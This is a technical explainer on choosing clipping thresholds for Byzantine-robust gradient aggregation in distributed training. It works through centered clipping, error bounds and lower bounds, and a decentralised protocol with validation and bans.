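# Choosing clipping thresholds for Byzantine-robust aggregation when the number of adversaries is unknown

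## How one worker can move an average anywhere, and what clipping does about it

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Ordinary distributed training averages the results. A robust method replaces the average with a calculation that a minority of bad results can change only by a limited amount. Clipping, one of the simplest methods, takes every result that is too far from a reference point and moves it closer to that point before averaging. The clipping threshold is the distance beyond which a result is clipped. The right threshold depends on how many of the computers return wrong results, which the person setting it seldom knows.

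### Workers, gradients and the Byzantine model

A model's parameters are a list of numbers that training adjusts to reduce a loss, which measures the model's error on data. The gradient is a vector that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. In distributed training, a server sends the current parameters to n workers, and each worker computes a gradient on its own sample of data and sends it back. The server combines the n vectors into one using a function called the aggregation rule, takes the step, and starts the next round. The default rule is the average, because the honest gradients are noisy estimates of much the same quantity and averaging cancels much of the noise.

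Some systems have no server. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents one in which people pool their own machines over the internet and do the aggregation among themselves. Choosing an aggregation rule is the same problem with or without a server.

A Byzantine worker may send any vector. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982. The cause can be malice, but *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) also lists hardware malfunctions and poisoned data. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, a fraction δ = f/n, and the server cannot tell which.

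The usual assumptions about these f workers are pessimistic. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that they know the aggregation rule and what every other worker is sending, and that they can coordinate their messages. It also assumes a reliable server, which substitutes a vector of zeros for any worker that fails to answer. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) makes the same assumption of full knowledge and adds that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training.

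The Byzantine model assumes informed, coordinated attackers, which is far too pessimistic for most real faults. A failing memory chip, for example, does not adapt its errors to other workers' gradients. The model is still useful because a guarantee that holds against such attackers also covers the chip, but thresholds derived from it tend to be cautious.

### One worker against the average

Under these assumptions, an attacker who controls a single worker can make the plain average equal any vector z. If the other n − 1 messages sum to S, the worker sends nz − S. The total is then nz, and dividing by n gives z.

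In a simple example with ten workers and single-coordinate gradients, nine honest workers each send 1. The attacker controls the tenth worker and wants the average to be −5, so that worker sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59, and the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5. The server then steps in the wrong direction, and the step is five times as long as the correct one.

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that one worker can move the result anywhere under any rule that multiplies each message by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the products. Weighting workers by the size of their datasets therefore does not help. Giving the adversary a weight of zero would help, but only if we already knew which worker it was. The result also opens their conference paper from later that year, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), and remains the standard starting point. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient,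 Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still names this vulnerability as the main weakness of standard distributed methods.

Adding honest workers does not weaken the attack, because the attacker can send a longer vector to compensate. Secrecy also offers little protection, because if the attacker misjudges S by e, the average misses z by only e/n.

In the example, −59 is clearly the outlier, and an obvious remedy is to select the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. If eight of the ten workers send 1, one Byzantine worker sends −53 and the other sends −5, the average of all ten is −5, which is exactly what the second Byzantine worker sent. The message nearest the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule selects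 −5. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum instead, which scores each message by its squared distances to only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. This keeps the distant −53 out of the other messages' scores. But the rule depends on f, so whoever runs Krum has to supply it.

### Clipping

Clipping keeps every message in the average but limits each message's length. Clipping a vector u at a threshold τ multiplies it by min(1, τ/‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. This shortens any vector longer than τ to length τ without changing its direction, and leaves all other vectors unchanged.

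Lengths depend on where one measures from, and the origin is often a poor choice, because honest gradients may be long and all point the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore measure from a current estimate v of the honest average. Their rule, centered clipping, replaces v by

v′ = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is the message of worker i and the sum runs over all n workers. In words: take each message's difference from v, clip it at τ, average the clipped differences and add the result to v. The server may repeat the step from the new estimate. By default Karimireddy and colleagues take one step per round and start from the previous round's output, which makes the rule nearly as cheap as averaging. Neither f nor δ appears in the formula. The number of Byzantine workers matters only through the choice of τ.

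Suppose the server in the ten-worker example clips about v = 0 and takes one step. The honest average is 1, and the aggregation error is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average.

| Threshold τ | Each honest message becomes | The message −59 becomes | Result | Aggregation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −59 | −5 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
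| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

A threshold of 100 is larger than every message, so clipping changes nothing. A threshold of 2 shrinks only the attacker's message, and the result is close to the true value. A threshold of 0.5 reduces the attacker's influence further, but the result is worse than at 2 because clipping also halves the nine honest messages.

The first row understates the damage an attacker can do when τ is 100. An attacker who knows the threshold can send −100 instead of −59, which moves the result to (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1. Anything below −100 has the same effect because it is clipped to −100. Even a poorly chosen threshold therefore limits the damage, but this limit is too loose to be useful.

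### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The table shows why τ is hard to choose without knowing the number of Byzantine workers, f. After clipping, each Byzantine difference has length at most τ, so f of them can shift the sum by at most fτ and the result by at most fτ/n. Gorbunov and colleagues give the same bound for their own system and note that the attackers can choose the direction of the shift. With ten workers and τ = 2, the bound is 0.2 for one Byzantine worker and 0.6 for three. Going from one to three at the same τ lowers the result in the example from 0.7 to (7 − 6)/10 = 0.1.

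This is a reason to choose a small τ, but a small τ also damages honest messages, by an amount that depends on how widely they scatter. The spread ρ is defined so that the expected squared distance between any two honest messages is at most ρ². If honest gradients are independent estimates of one true gradient, each with variance σ², then ρ² = 2σ².

In the convenient case every honest message lies within some known distance R of the reference point. The server sets τ = R and clipping touches no honest message. The result then differs from the honest average only because f of the n places in the average hold Byzantine vectors instead of honest ones, and since both kinds lie within R of the centre, the difference is at most 2fR/n. The row for τ = 1 meets this bound exactly: 2 × 1 × 1/10 = 0.2, the gap between 0.8 and 1. (Karimireddy and colleagues use the same case to introduce their proof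 and put the shift at fR/n. They count what the Byzantine vectors add and leave out the honest share that they displace.)

Real gradients seldom come with such an R. Their distances from the centre have a tail, and any practical threshold τ cuts some of it off. A short argument in the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues bounds the effect on honest messages. Clipping moves an honest message at distance r from the centre only if r is greater than τ. It then moves the message by less than r, which is itself less than r²/τ. On average, then, clipping displaces honest messages by no more than their mean squared distance from the centre divided by τ.

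Doubling τ doubles the maximum that Byzantine workers can add and halves this bound on the harm to honest messages. The best threshold balances the two, but its formula contains δ, so it applies only when the number of Byzantine workers is known. A poor reference point increases the bound, because the mean squared distance includes the reference point's error as well as the spread of the honest messages.

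### Between the mean and the geometric median

Repeating the clipping step can make a small threshold more accurate than a larger one, even if it was less accurate after one step. With τ = 0.5, the estimate in the ten-worker example moves from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.8, 0.93 and 0.943, and settles at about 0.944. With τ = 2, it settles at about 0.778.

The estimate v stops moving when the clipped differences add up to zero. If τ is larger than every distance, clipping changes nothing, so the plain differences add up to zero and v is the mean. If τ is smaller than every distance, each clipped difference has length exactly τ, so a message's direction from v matters but its distance does not. The estimate then settles at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*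 (2020) proves that centered clipping, once it has converged, equals the geometric median in the limit as τ goes to zero.

A tiny threshold gives a median only if the server takes enough steps to converge. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) points out that if τ goes to zero while the number of steps stays fixed, the output is the initial guess. In the example with τ = 0.001, a step from 0 moves the estimate by 0.0008, so the server would need about 1,250 steps to come near 1. With the default single step, it would return the previous round's answer almost unchanged.

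Gaucher and colleagues also identify the steps as gradient descent on the Huber loss, a function from robust statistics that grows with the square of the distance up to τ and linearly beyond it. τ therefore sets the distance at which the loss switches from a squared form, which the mean minimizes, to a linear form, which the median minimizes.

Always using a tiny threshold and enough steps looks attractive in the example only because the nine honest messages are identical. When honest messages differ, their median can differ from their mean, and training needs the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give the case of numbers above 1 with density 3/x⁴, a distribution with a long upper tail, whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. More data doesn't close this gap, which exists even when there are no Byzantine workers.

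They found the same effect in training. They thinned a set of images of handwritten digits so that each digit was half as common as the one before, then divided it among 16 honest workers. Rules based on the median or the geometric median stalled at 75% accuracy, the share of the data made up by the two most common digits, because they treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. Centered clipping was not limited to 75%. A threshold that is too small therefore harms workers with unusual data, even in a run that nobody attacks.

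### Why every rule fails at one half

The breakdown point of a rule is the fraction of Byzantine workers at which its aggregation error can become unbounded. For the average of n workers it is 1/n, because one Byzantine worker is enough. No rule has a breakdown point above one half.

Suppose five of the ten workers send a and the other five send b. Even if the server is given that exactly five workers are Byzantine and that the honest workers agree perfectly (ρ = 0), it cannot determine whether a or b is the honest value, because the ten messages are the same in either case. Its output must be at least half the distance between a and b away from one of them, and the attacker can make that distance arbitrarily large. Karimireddy and colleagues use this argument, which also applies when Byzantine workers outnumber honest ones. The limit does not come from f being unknown, since the server has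 f in this example.

Clipping still fails when half the workers are Byzantine. One step moves the estimate at most τ from its starting point, however many workers are Byzantine, but this bound doesn't keep the estimate close to the honest average. For example, if five of ten workers send −59 and we clip about 0 with τ = 1, the clipped messages cancel and the result is 0, whether the honest workers all send 1 or all send 1,000.

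Adversaries can also do damage when they make up well under half of the workers. The robustness coefficient κ measures this more finely than the breakdown point does. It is the worst-case ratio of a rule's aggregation error to the variance of the honest vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that κ can be finite only if n > 2f, and that it is then at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

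A case with f = 3 shows where this floor comes from. Seven workers send 0 and three send 1. If the three are Byzantine, the honest workers all agree on 0, so a rule with a finite κ must return 0. But the Byzantine workers may instead be three of the seven that sent 0. The honest messages are then three 1s and four 0s, with mean 3/7 and variance 12/49, and the output 0 has a squared error of 9/49. The ratio of squared error to variance is 9/12 = 3/(10 − 6) = 0.75.

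For ten workers, the floor is 0.125 with one Byzantine worker, 0.33 with two, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. Trusting a single honest worker picked at random would give an expected error of 1, so with four Byzantine workers, even the best possible rule can do worse than that.

The limit of one half applies to a single aggregation. Over a whole training run, the limit can be lower when honest workers hold different data. Gaucher and colleagues assume that the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average g is at most G² + B²‖g‖². G², the heterogeneity, covers disagreement that remains even where g is zero, and B² covers disagreement that grows with the size of g. Under this assumption, a theorem they take from earlier work shows that no algorithm has a meaningful guarantee if f/n exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B² is 0, a third when it is 1, and a quarter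 when it is 2.

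## Setting the threshold when the number of Byzantine workers is known

A server that knows δ can balance the two errors by setting the threshold to τ = ρ/√δ, up to a constant. The constant matters in practice, because published analyses that agree on this form can differ by a factor of three in the threshold.

### Balancing the two errors

Clipping at τ moves honest messages, on average, by at most their mean squared distance from the reference point divided by τ. Suppose that this mean squared distance is no more than ρ². A reference point as good as an honest message picked at random meets the condition on average, because ρ² already bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages. Clipping then shifts the honest part of the average by at most ρ²/τ, and the Byzantine workers shift it by at most δτ. Together they move the output by at most

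ρ²/τ + δτ.

The derivative of this sum with respect to τ is −ρ²/τ² + δ, which is zero at τ = ρ/√δ. At that threshold each term equals √δ·ρ, so the sum is 2√δ·ρ and the squared error is at most 4δρ².

With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, the threshold is 3.2ρ and the bound on the squared error is 0.4ρ². With a hundred workers and one Byzantine, the threshold rises to 10ρ and the bound falls to 0.04ρ². If no worker is Byzantine, the threshold is infinite and the rule is the plain average.

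This sum omits the error from Byzantine vectors displacing honest ones in the average. That error is at most δ times the distance from the reference point to the honest average, or about δρ. For δ = 0.01, it is about 0.01ρ, compared with 0.2ρ from the two main terms.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) follow the same steps in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* to derive the same threshold and factor of 4 for networks without a server, in which each worker averages with its neighbours. They trace the threshold to an earlier method called ClippedGossip.

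A threshold of ρ/√δ never clips more honest messages than there are Byzantine workers. If more than a fraction δ of the honest messages lay farther away than ρ/√δ, their mean squared distance would exceed δ × ρ²/δ = ρ², which contradicts the assumption.

The ideal threshold clips exactly as many honest messages as there are Byzantine workers. Raising τ slightly lets every clipped honest message keep that much more of its length, but it also lets every Byzantine worker send a message that much longer. This helps as long as the clipped honest messages outnumber the Byzantine workers. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the ideal threshold lowers the factor from 4 to 1. However, the server could find it only by knowing which workers are honest, and then it would not need clipping. They raise the same objection to computing ρ/√δ from the honest messages' actual distances. A bound ρ obtained in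 some other way avoids the problem, since one can know how widely honest gradients scatter without knowing which workers are honest.

Part of the factor of 4 comes from a loose inequality. Clipping shortens a message at distance r > τ by r − τ, which the derivation bounds by r²/τ. Since (r − 2τ)² ≥ 0, r − τ is in fact at most r²/(4τ). With this tighter bound, the sum becomes ρ²/(4τ) + δτ, the best threshold is ρ/(2√δ), and the squared error is at most δρ². Even in this simplest derivation, the choice of inequality changes the recommended threshold by a factor of two.

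A threshold can satisfy an error bound proportional to ρ² only if it shrinks along with the spread ρ. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives an example in which any fixed threshold fails. With ten workers, suppose that nine honest ones send 0, the Byzantine one sends τ/2, and the server starts from 0. Every message is within the threshold, so the server clips nothing and returns τ/20, however many steps it takes. But the honest messages are identical, so ρ is zero and the bound requires an error of zero.

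### The error no rule can avoid

No aggregation rule can improve on the order of this bound if the only information the server has about honest messages is their spread. Karimireddy and colleagues show this by adapting a standard argument from robust statistics. Like the argument for the limit of one half, it compares two situations that the server cannot distinguish.

In the first situation, every worker is honest and sends a single number, which is ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. The expected squared difference between two such messages is just under ρ², as the assumption requires, and their mean is √δ·ρ/2. In the second situation, all the honest workers send 0, and as many Byzantine workers send ρ/√δ as honest workers did in the first. At least half the time, no more than δn workers send ρ/√δ in the first situation, so the adversary has enough workers to imitate that situation.

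In an example with 100 workers, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, about five workers send 3.16 and the rest send 0. The right answer is about 0.158 if those five are honest workers with unusual data, and 0 if they are attackers.

The two correct answers differ by √δ·ρ/2, or δρ²/4 when squared, so an output halfway between them has a squared error of δρ²/16 in both situations. The theorem as printed states a lower bound of δρ², but the proof establishes it only up to a constant. The honest outliers in this construction lie exactly at the threshold distance, ρ/√δ, where messages can be common enough to affect the average but still rare enough for the adversary to fake.

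This floor depends on the assumptions about honest messages. A bound on their spread allows a few to lie very far out, but Gaussian noise hardly ever produces such messages. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves a lower bound for Gaussian messages in which the part due to Byzantine workers is of order δ in distance, and so δ² when squared. It also presents rules that match that order. For δ = 0.01, δ² is a hundred times smaller than δ.

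Clipping at ρ/√δ allows for a long tail in the honest messages. If they have no such tail, a smaller threshold is better, because an attacker can always use the full threshold. For example, if no honest message lies more than R = 2ρ from the reference point, the server can clip at R. By the earlier bound of 2fR/n, the error is then at most 4δρ, or 16δ²ρ² when squared. For δ = 0.01, the squared bound is 0.0016ρ², compared with 0.04ρ² from the general formula.

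The square root of δ also appears in limits on whole training runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that when honest workers hold different data, no method in the class studied can guarantee a final gradient length below the order of √δ·G times a factor that depends on the aggregation rule. This limit holds however many gradients the workers compute.

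### The theorem for centered clipping

The two-term derivation treats the honest messages as fixed vectors, but in training they are random. Squaring the term for clipped honest messages produces fourth powers of their distances, and a bound on the spread does not limit the average of those fourth powers. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the average effect of clipping separately from its random variation.

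They consider a rule good if its expected aggregation error is at most cδρ², for some constant c, whenever the Byzantine fraction is below a stated maximum. To show that centered clipping meets this standard, they track the estimate v_l after l steps. Let μ be the expected honest message, and let B_l² be a known bound on the expected squared distance between v_l and μ. They assume for now that v_l is independent of the honest messages about to be clipped. The error after the next step then has three parts.

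The first is bias, the average displacement that clipping causes in honest messages. Its square is at most (4ρ² + (4/3)B_l²)²/τ². This bound is the square of the familiar "mean squared distance divided by τ", with the reference point's error included.

The second part is the variance of the average of the clipped honest messages. Clipping cannot increase the variance of a message, and averaging at least n/2 independent honest messages divides that variance by their number, so this part is at most 2ρ²/n. If at least one worker is Byzantine, 1/n is at most δ, and the bound becomes 2δρ².

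The third comes from the Byzantine workers. A clipped Byzantine message lies within τ of v_l, and v_l is about B_l away from μ, so the message's expected squared distance from μ is at most (4/3)τ² + 4B_l².

In the combined bound, the first two parts carry a weight of 2(1 − δ)² and the third a weight of 2δ². A larger τ reduces the bias and increases the Byzantine part, as in the two-term derivation. The paper sets the radius at

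τ_l² = 4(1 − δ)(4ρ² + (4/3)B_l²)/(√3·δ),

and bounds the expected squared distance from μ after the step by 8δB_l² + 22δρ².

One step is enough from a good starting point because the bound multiplies the old error B_l² by 8δ. If B_l² is at most ρ², the new error is at most 30δρ², which already has the required form. The server therefore only needs a starting point whose error is comparable to the spread. If the mean squared length of honest messages is a few times ρ², the zero vector will do.

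From a bad start the server has to repeat the step, and the proof becomes harder. After one step the estimate depends on the very messages that the server is about to clip again. Karimireddy and colleagues can then no longer count on averaging to reduce the variance, and the second part grows from 2δρ² to ρ². For Byzantine fractions up to 0.15, the bound on the estimate's error now follows the recursion

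B_{l+1}² = 6.45δB_l² + 5ρ².

Each step shrinks the old error but adds another 5ρ², so the bound levels off at 5ρ²/(1 − 6.45δ), which is about 154ρ² at δ = 0.15. Repeating the step brings the estimate within some multiple of the spread, but this argument does not prove that it brings the error down to the order of δρ².

The final part of the proof splits the workers at random into two groups. The server runs the repeated steps on two thirds of them, then takes a single step from the resulting estimate using the remaining third. Those last messages played no part in producing the estimate, so independence holds again and the better one-step bound applies. In the worst case all the Byzantine workers fall into one group, so the proof has to allow for a fraction of 1.5δ in the larger group and 3δ in the smaller. For δ up to 0.1, the complete result is

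E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)^l · 3B_0² + 4000δρ²,

where x̄ is the honest average and B_0² bounds the expected squared error of the initial guess.

Implementations do not normally split the workers. Karimireddy and colleagues call the split a technicality and expect the version without it to have a similar guarantee, but they leave the proof to future work. A single clipping step from the previous round's output needs no split if the workers draw fresh gradients each round, because that output is then independent of the new messages. Momentum removes this independence by mixing old gradients into the new messages.

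The printed radius does not match the printed constants. With the terms above, the part of the bound that depends on τ is 2(1 − δ)²(4ρ² + (4/3)B_l²)²/τ² + (8/3)δ²τ², and it is smallest at

τ_l² = (√3/2)(1 − δ)(4ρ² + (4/3)B_l²)/δ.

This is 3/8 of the printed value, and it reproduces the paper's coefficients exactly, including the 6.158 underlying the 6.45 in the recursion. The printed τ² therefore appears to be 8/3 times too large, which makes τ 1.63 times too large. With the printed τ, the one-step bound from a start with B = ρ rises from 30δρ² to about 41δρ². The recursion also stops shrinking the old error once δ exceeds about 0.07, although the theorem allows δ up to 0.1. The result keeps the same form, but code that uses the printed formula will set a larger threshold than the proof calls for.

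### What the constants mean in practice

Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, analyse a variant of clipping. When a message is farther than R from the reference point, their rule ignores its difference from that point instead of shortening it. If the expected squared distance of an honest message from the reference point is at most V², they choose R² = V²/δ and prove an expected squared error of at most 10δV². This radius has the same form as before.

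The table compares these thresholds. The first row assumes that the honest messages' mean squared distance from the reference point is ρ². The last three rows assume a starting error of B = ρ, which gives V² = 1.5ρ².

| Threshold | τ at δ = 0.1 | τ at δ = 0.01 | Bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-term derivation | 3.2ρ | 10ρ | 4δρ² |
| Otsuka and colleagues, ignoring distant messages | 3.9ρ | 12.2ρ | 15δρ² |
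| Karimireddy and colleagues, recomputed minimum | 6.4ρ | 21.4ρ | 30δρ² |
| Karimireddy and colleagues, as printed | 10.5ρ | 34.9ρ | about 41δρ² |

The proof's loose constants affect the method as well as its guarantee, because the server uses them to set the threshold. A larger threshold lets Byzantine workers shift the average further. At δ = 0.1 and τ = 10.5ρ, they can shift it by 1.05ρ. This is more than the error of the starting point, so a clipping step could leave the server with a worse estimate than if it had ignored the round's messages. At τ = 3.2ρ, the largest shift is 0.32ρ.

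Much of the excess comes from how the proof handles the starting error. The proof bounds the honest messages' mean squared distance from the reference point by 4ρ² + (4/3)B², which is 5.3ρ² when B = ρ. But if the reference point is independent of the messages, as assumed in the one-step argument, the cross term averages to zero and the mean squared distance is at most ρ²/2 + B², or 1.5ρ² when B = ρ. This smaller bound favours the thresholds near the top of the table for a single step from a decent start.

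The constant of 4000 makes the guarantee too loose to be directly useful. At δ = 0.1, it allows a squared error of 400ρ², whereas the message of one randomly chosen honest worker would have a squared error of about ρ²/2. The guarantee falls below ρ² only when fewer than one worker in 4,000 is Byzantine. The one-step bound of 30δρ² is more informative, but it falls below ρ² only when δ is less than 1/30.

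The constant 4000 is large mostly because it has to cover δ = 0.1, the edge of the permitted range. There the larger group may be 15% Byzantine, the recursion barely shrinks the error, and the last step multiplies the resulting 154ρ² by 24δ. With δ = 0.01, the error bound levels off near 5.5ρ², and the same argument gives a constant of about 400. The smaller δ also requires fewer steps. At δ = 0.1, each step multiplies the initial error's share of the bound by 0.97, so reducing that share tenfold takes 76 steps, compared with one step at δ = 0.01.

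Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimize these constants. The theorem shows that the error scales with δ and ρ² in the same way as the lower bound for every rule. Its upper bound of 4000δρ² is 64,000 times the lower bound of δρ²/16, and a user cannot tell from the theorem alone where in that range a given system will fall.

Published experiments rarely use the formula. Karimireddy and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, each with one, three and five clipping steps, while training an image classifier on 25 workers without momentum. Final accuracy hardly changed, so they concluded that the method is stable. But two of the attacks they used hide small perturbations within the normal variation of honest gradients, and these messages are too short for a threshold of 1,000 to affect. An attacker who knew the threshold could have sent far longer messages, so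 the test does not show that 1,000 is safe. Their main experiments also had 5 or 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, well above the 10% that the theorem covers.

Later papers have often used a round number for τ. *FedSECA* (2024) uses τ = 100 and three steps to compare centered clipping with other rules. Otsuka and colleagues also use τ = 100 in an experiment on handwritten digits with 5 Byzantine workers out of 20. At δ = 0.25, the formula ρ/√δ gives 100 only if ρ is 50. Two of their attacks send vectors of length 10, a tenth of the threshold. Their method also applies a second limit, set at 1, to repeated messages from the same worker, and this limit provides much of the defense against those attacks. Good results at τ = 100 are therefore weak evidence for using the same value in another system, where gradients may be a hundred times longer or shorter.

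### What the server has to know

Centered clipping processes each message separately and averages the results. Otsuka and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind needs information from outside the messages. Suppose a rule applies a fixed function h to every message and averages the outputs. Let n − 1 honest workers send a while one Byzantine worker sends y. The honest spread ρ is zero, so an error bound of cδρ² requires the output to be exactly a, whatever y is. Setting y = a shows that h(a) = a. This holds for every a, so the rule is the plain average, which the Byzantine worker can move anywhere. Centered clipping avoids this problem because the server also supplies a reference point and a threshold.

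The server needs ρ, B and δ to calculate that threshold from the formula. In the simple formula, τ is proportional to the spread ρ, so doubling ρ doubles τ. ρ must describe the honest messages alone. If the server estimates it from every message it receives, attackers can make the estimate, and therefore the threshold, as large as they like by sending a few long vectors.

The starting error B matters little while it is comparable to ρ, because B² has a third of the weight of ρ² in the radius, but it dominates when the start is poor. If 1% of the workers are Byzantine and the first guess is off by 100ρ, the printed formula and the recursion give thresholds of about 1,750ρ, 450ρ, 120ρ and 58ρ in the first four steps, before levelling off near 50ρ. The theorem's thresholds thus decrease over the steps, whereas implementations usually use a fixed one. With a fixed threshold chosen for a good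 start, the estimate would take many steps to recover from a poor one, since no step can move it by more than τ.

The theorem needs only an upper bound δ on the fraction of Byzantine workers. Karimireddy and colleagues require at least (1 − δ)n honest workers, and Shi and colleagues define δ as an estimate no smaller than the true fraction. The guarantee still holds when fewer workers misbehave, but the threshold and the error bound depend on the δ the server uses rather than the actual number of attackers.

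## What the guarantee loses when the number is unknown

Gorbunov and colleagues analyse the same training protocol with and without a known number of active attackers. When the number is unknown, they set the clipping threshold τ to infinity, which turns clipping off, and rely on a distance check and on banning workers that cheat. For non-convex losses, this makes the Byzantine term in their bound on training time n times larger, where n is the number of workers. The constants left out of the bounds cancel nearly all of this increase, which would otherwise be a hundredfold with 100 workers.

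### A protocol with checks and bans

The protocol has no server. Each worker cuts its gradient into n slices and sends slice j to worker j, which aggregates the n versions of that slice by centered clipping and returns the result to everyone. A Byzantine worker can therefore misreport its own gradient or the aggregate it computes.

All workers can read the whole dataset, and a public random seed fixes which examples each worker uses in a round, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient. Workers publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of their gradient before sending it, which stops them from changing it later. After each round, a shared random draw that attackers cannot predict picks m validators and m workers for them to check. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own. If it reports a mismatch, all the other workers repeat the calculation and ban either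 the validator or the target, whichever was wrong.

Some violations, such as a message that never arrived, are visible to only one worker. That worker can have the offender removed, but only by leaving as well. Each use of this rule removes at least one Byzantine worker and at most one honest worker, so a Byzantine minority only shrinks its own share by abusing it.

Detecting lies about aggregated slices requires another test. Centered clipping has converged when the clipped differences add up to zero, so each worker publishes the component of its clipped difference along a random direction, and everyone checks that these components add up to zero. Attackers can misreport their components to hide a false result, but a validator who recomputes them will notice.

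A worker who cheats in a given round thus has about an m/n chance of being caught, so it can cheat about n/m times on average before it is banned. With 100 workers, four of them Byzantine, and one validator per round, that makes about 100 attacks per Byzantine worker and 400 in all. This total stays the same however long training lasts.

### What the workers know in the "known" case

Here, "known" means that every honest worker knows a, the exact number of Byzantine workers who attack in the current round. Byzantine workers can behave honestly for many rounds before attacking, so a user who is certain that four of the 100 workers are Byzantine still doesn't know a and gets only the guarantee for the unknown case. Gorbunov and colleagues call the assumption that a is known "not realistic" but use it because it lets them adjust τ better.

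Since m validators sit out each round, the workers put δ = a/(n − m) into the threshold formula of the centered clipping theorem, where n is the number of workers not yet banned. If nobody attacks, τ is infinite and the result is the exact average. Otherwise the slices that honest workers aggregate have the error that the theorem allows, and a separate check limits the error in the slices that Byzantine workers aggregate. Together they give an expected aggregation error of at most

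4043 · σ² · a/(n − m).

Nearly all of the 4043 is the theorem's own constant of 4000. (The proof applies that theorem with σ² in place of ρ². For independent gradients ρ² is 2σ², so the constant should be about twice as large. The figures below keep the printed one.)

### Without the count, no clipping

When the workers don't know a, the analysis sets τ = ∞ in every round, so honest aggregators compute a plain average. Gorbunov and colleagues justify this by noting that honest workers can at best know an upper bound on the Byzantine fraction, and that clipping based on such a bound cannot reach arbitrary accuracy without bans. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved that no method can reach arbitrary accuracy if its result stays the same when workers swap identities between rounds.

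This doesn't fully explain the choice, because the protocol does have bans. A better reason is that a finite threshold can distort the honest average in every round, even without an attack, and the distortion does not fade as training goes on. With an infinite threshold, the average is exact in every round without an attack, and the bans keep the number of attacked rounds finite.

But a single worker can move a plain average anywhere, so the protocol needs another limit. Each worker compares its own version of a slice with the aggregated one and reports whether they are farther apart than

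Δ = (1 + √3) · √2 · σ/√(n − m) ≈ 3.86 σ/√(n − m).

If more than half of the workers report a slice, all workers re-run that slice's aggregation. The noise in one honest slice is typically about σ/√(n − m), so the limit is nearly four times the normal distance. To set the limit, the workers need to know σ instead of the number of adversaries.

When the check passes, the aggregated slice is close to a large group of honest slices, which are in turn close to their own average. Adding up these distances over all slices bounds the expected aggregation error by zero in rounds without attackers and by 42σ² in rounds with attackers, whether there is one or four.

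One attacker can get fairly close to it. If the attacker shifts every slice in a direction unrelated to the honest noise, an honest worker measures a squared distance of about σ²/(n − m) plus the square of the shift. Most workers report nothing until that total exceeds Δ², or 14.9σ²/(n − m), so the squared shifts can add up to about 14σ² over the whole vector. A single honest worker's gradient has a squared error of only σ², so in such a round it would be more accurate to use the gradient of one honest worker picked at random.

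The check can also raise a false alarm when nobody attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that the squared noise exceeds t times its usual bound with probability below 1/t². With at least 170 active workers, the chance of a false alarm in a given round is then at most about 3/(n − m), or under 2%. With 99 active workers, the expression behind that bound gives 26%. A false alarm bans nobody, but it makes every worker repeat an aggregation. Attackers can also trigger alarms, but only about nf/m times before the bans stop them.

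### The two bounds on training time

The table gives the number of rounds that suffice to reach a target accuracy ε, omitting constant factors. For non-convex losses, the target is an expected squared gradient length of at most ε². For the others, it is an expected loss within ε of the minimum. L bounds how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters, and Δ₀ is the initial loss minus a lower bound on the loss. R₀ is the initial distance from the best parameters, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the best parameters.

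| Loss | Rounds without attackers | Added term, a known | Added term, a unknown | Growth for n = 100, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) | nδσ²/(mε²) | n²δσ²/(mε²) | 100-fold |
| Convex | LR₀²/ε + σ²R₀²/(nε²) | n√δσR₀/(mε) | n²δσR₀/(mε) | 20-fold |
| Strongly convex | (L/μ)·log(μR₀²/ε) + σ²/(nμε) | n√δσ/(m√(με)) | n²δσ/(m√(με)) | 20-fold |

The factor of n in the first row arises because the two proofs count attacks differently. If the workers know a, each attack adds about 1/n to the bound, so the 400 attacks in the example add about 4 in total, whatever their timing. If the workers don't know a, every round with an attack adds 1. The attackers then do best to take turns, which spreads their attacks over 400 rounds and adds 400. Attacking together would add only about 208, because the last of the four attackers would on average be gone after about 208 rounds.

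For convex losses, the proof adds up distances instead of squared distances, so a round with *a* attackers contributes about √(*a*/n) to the sum when the workers know *a*. This narrows the gap to n√δ, or 20.

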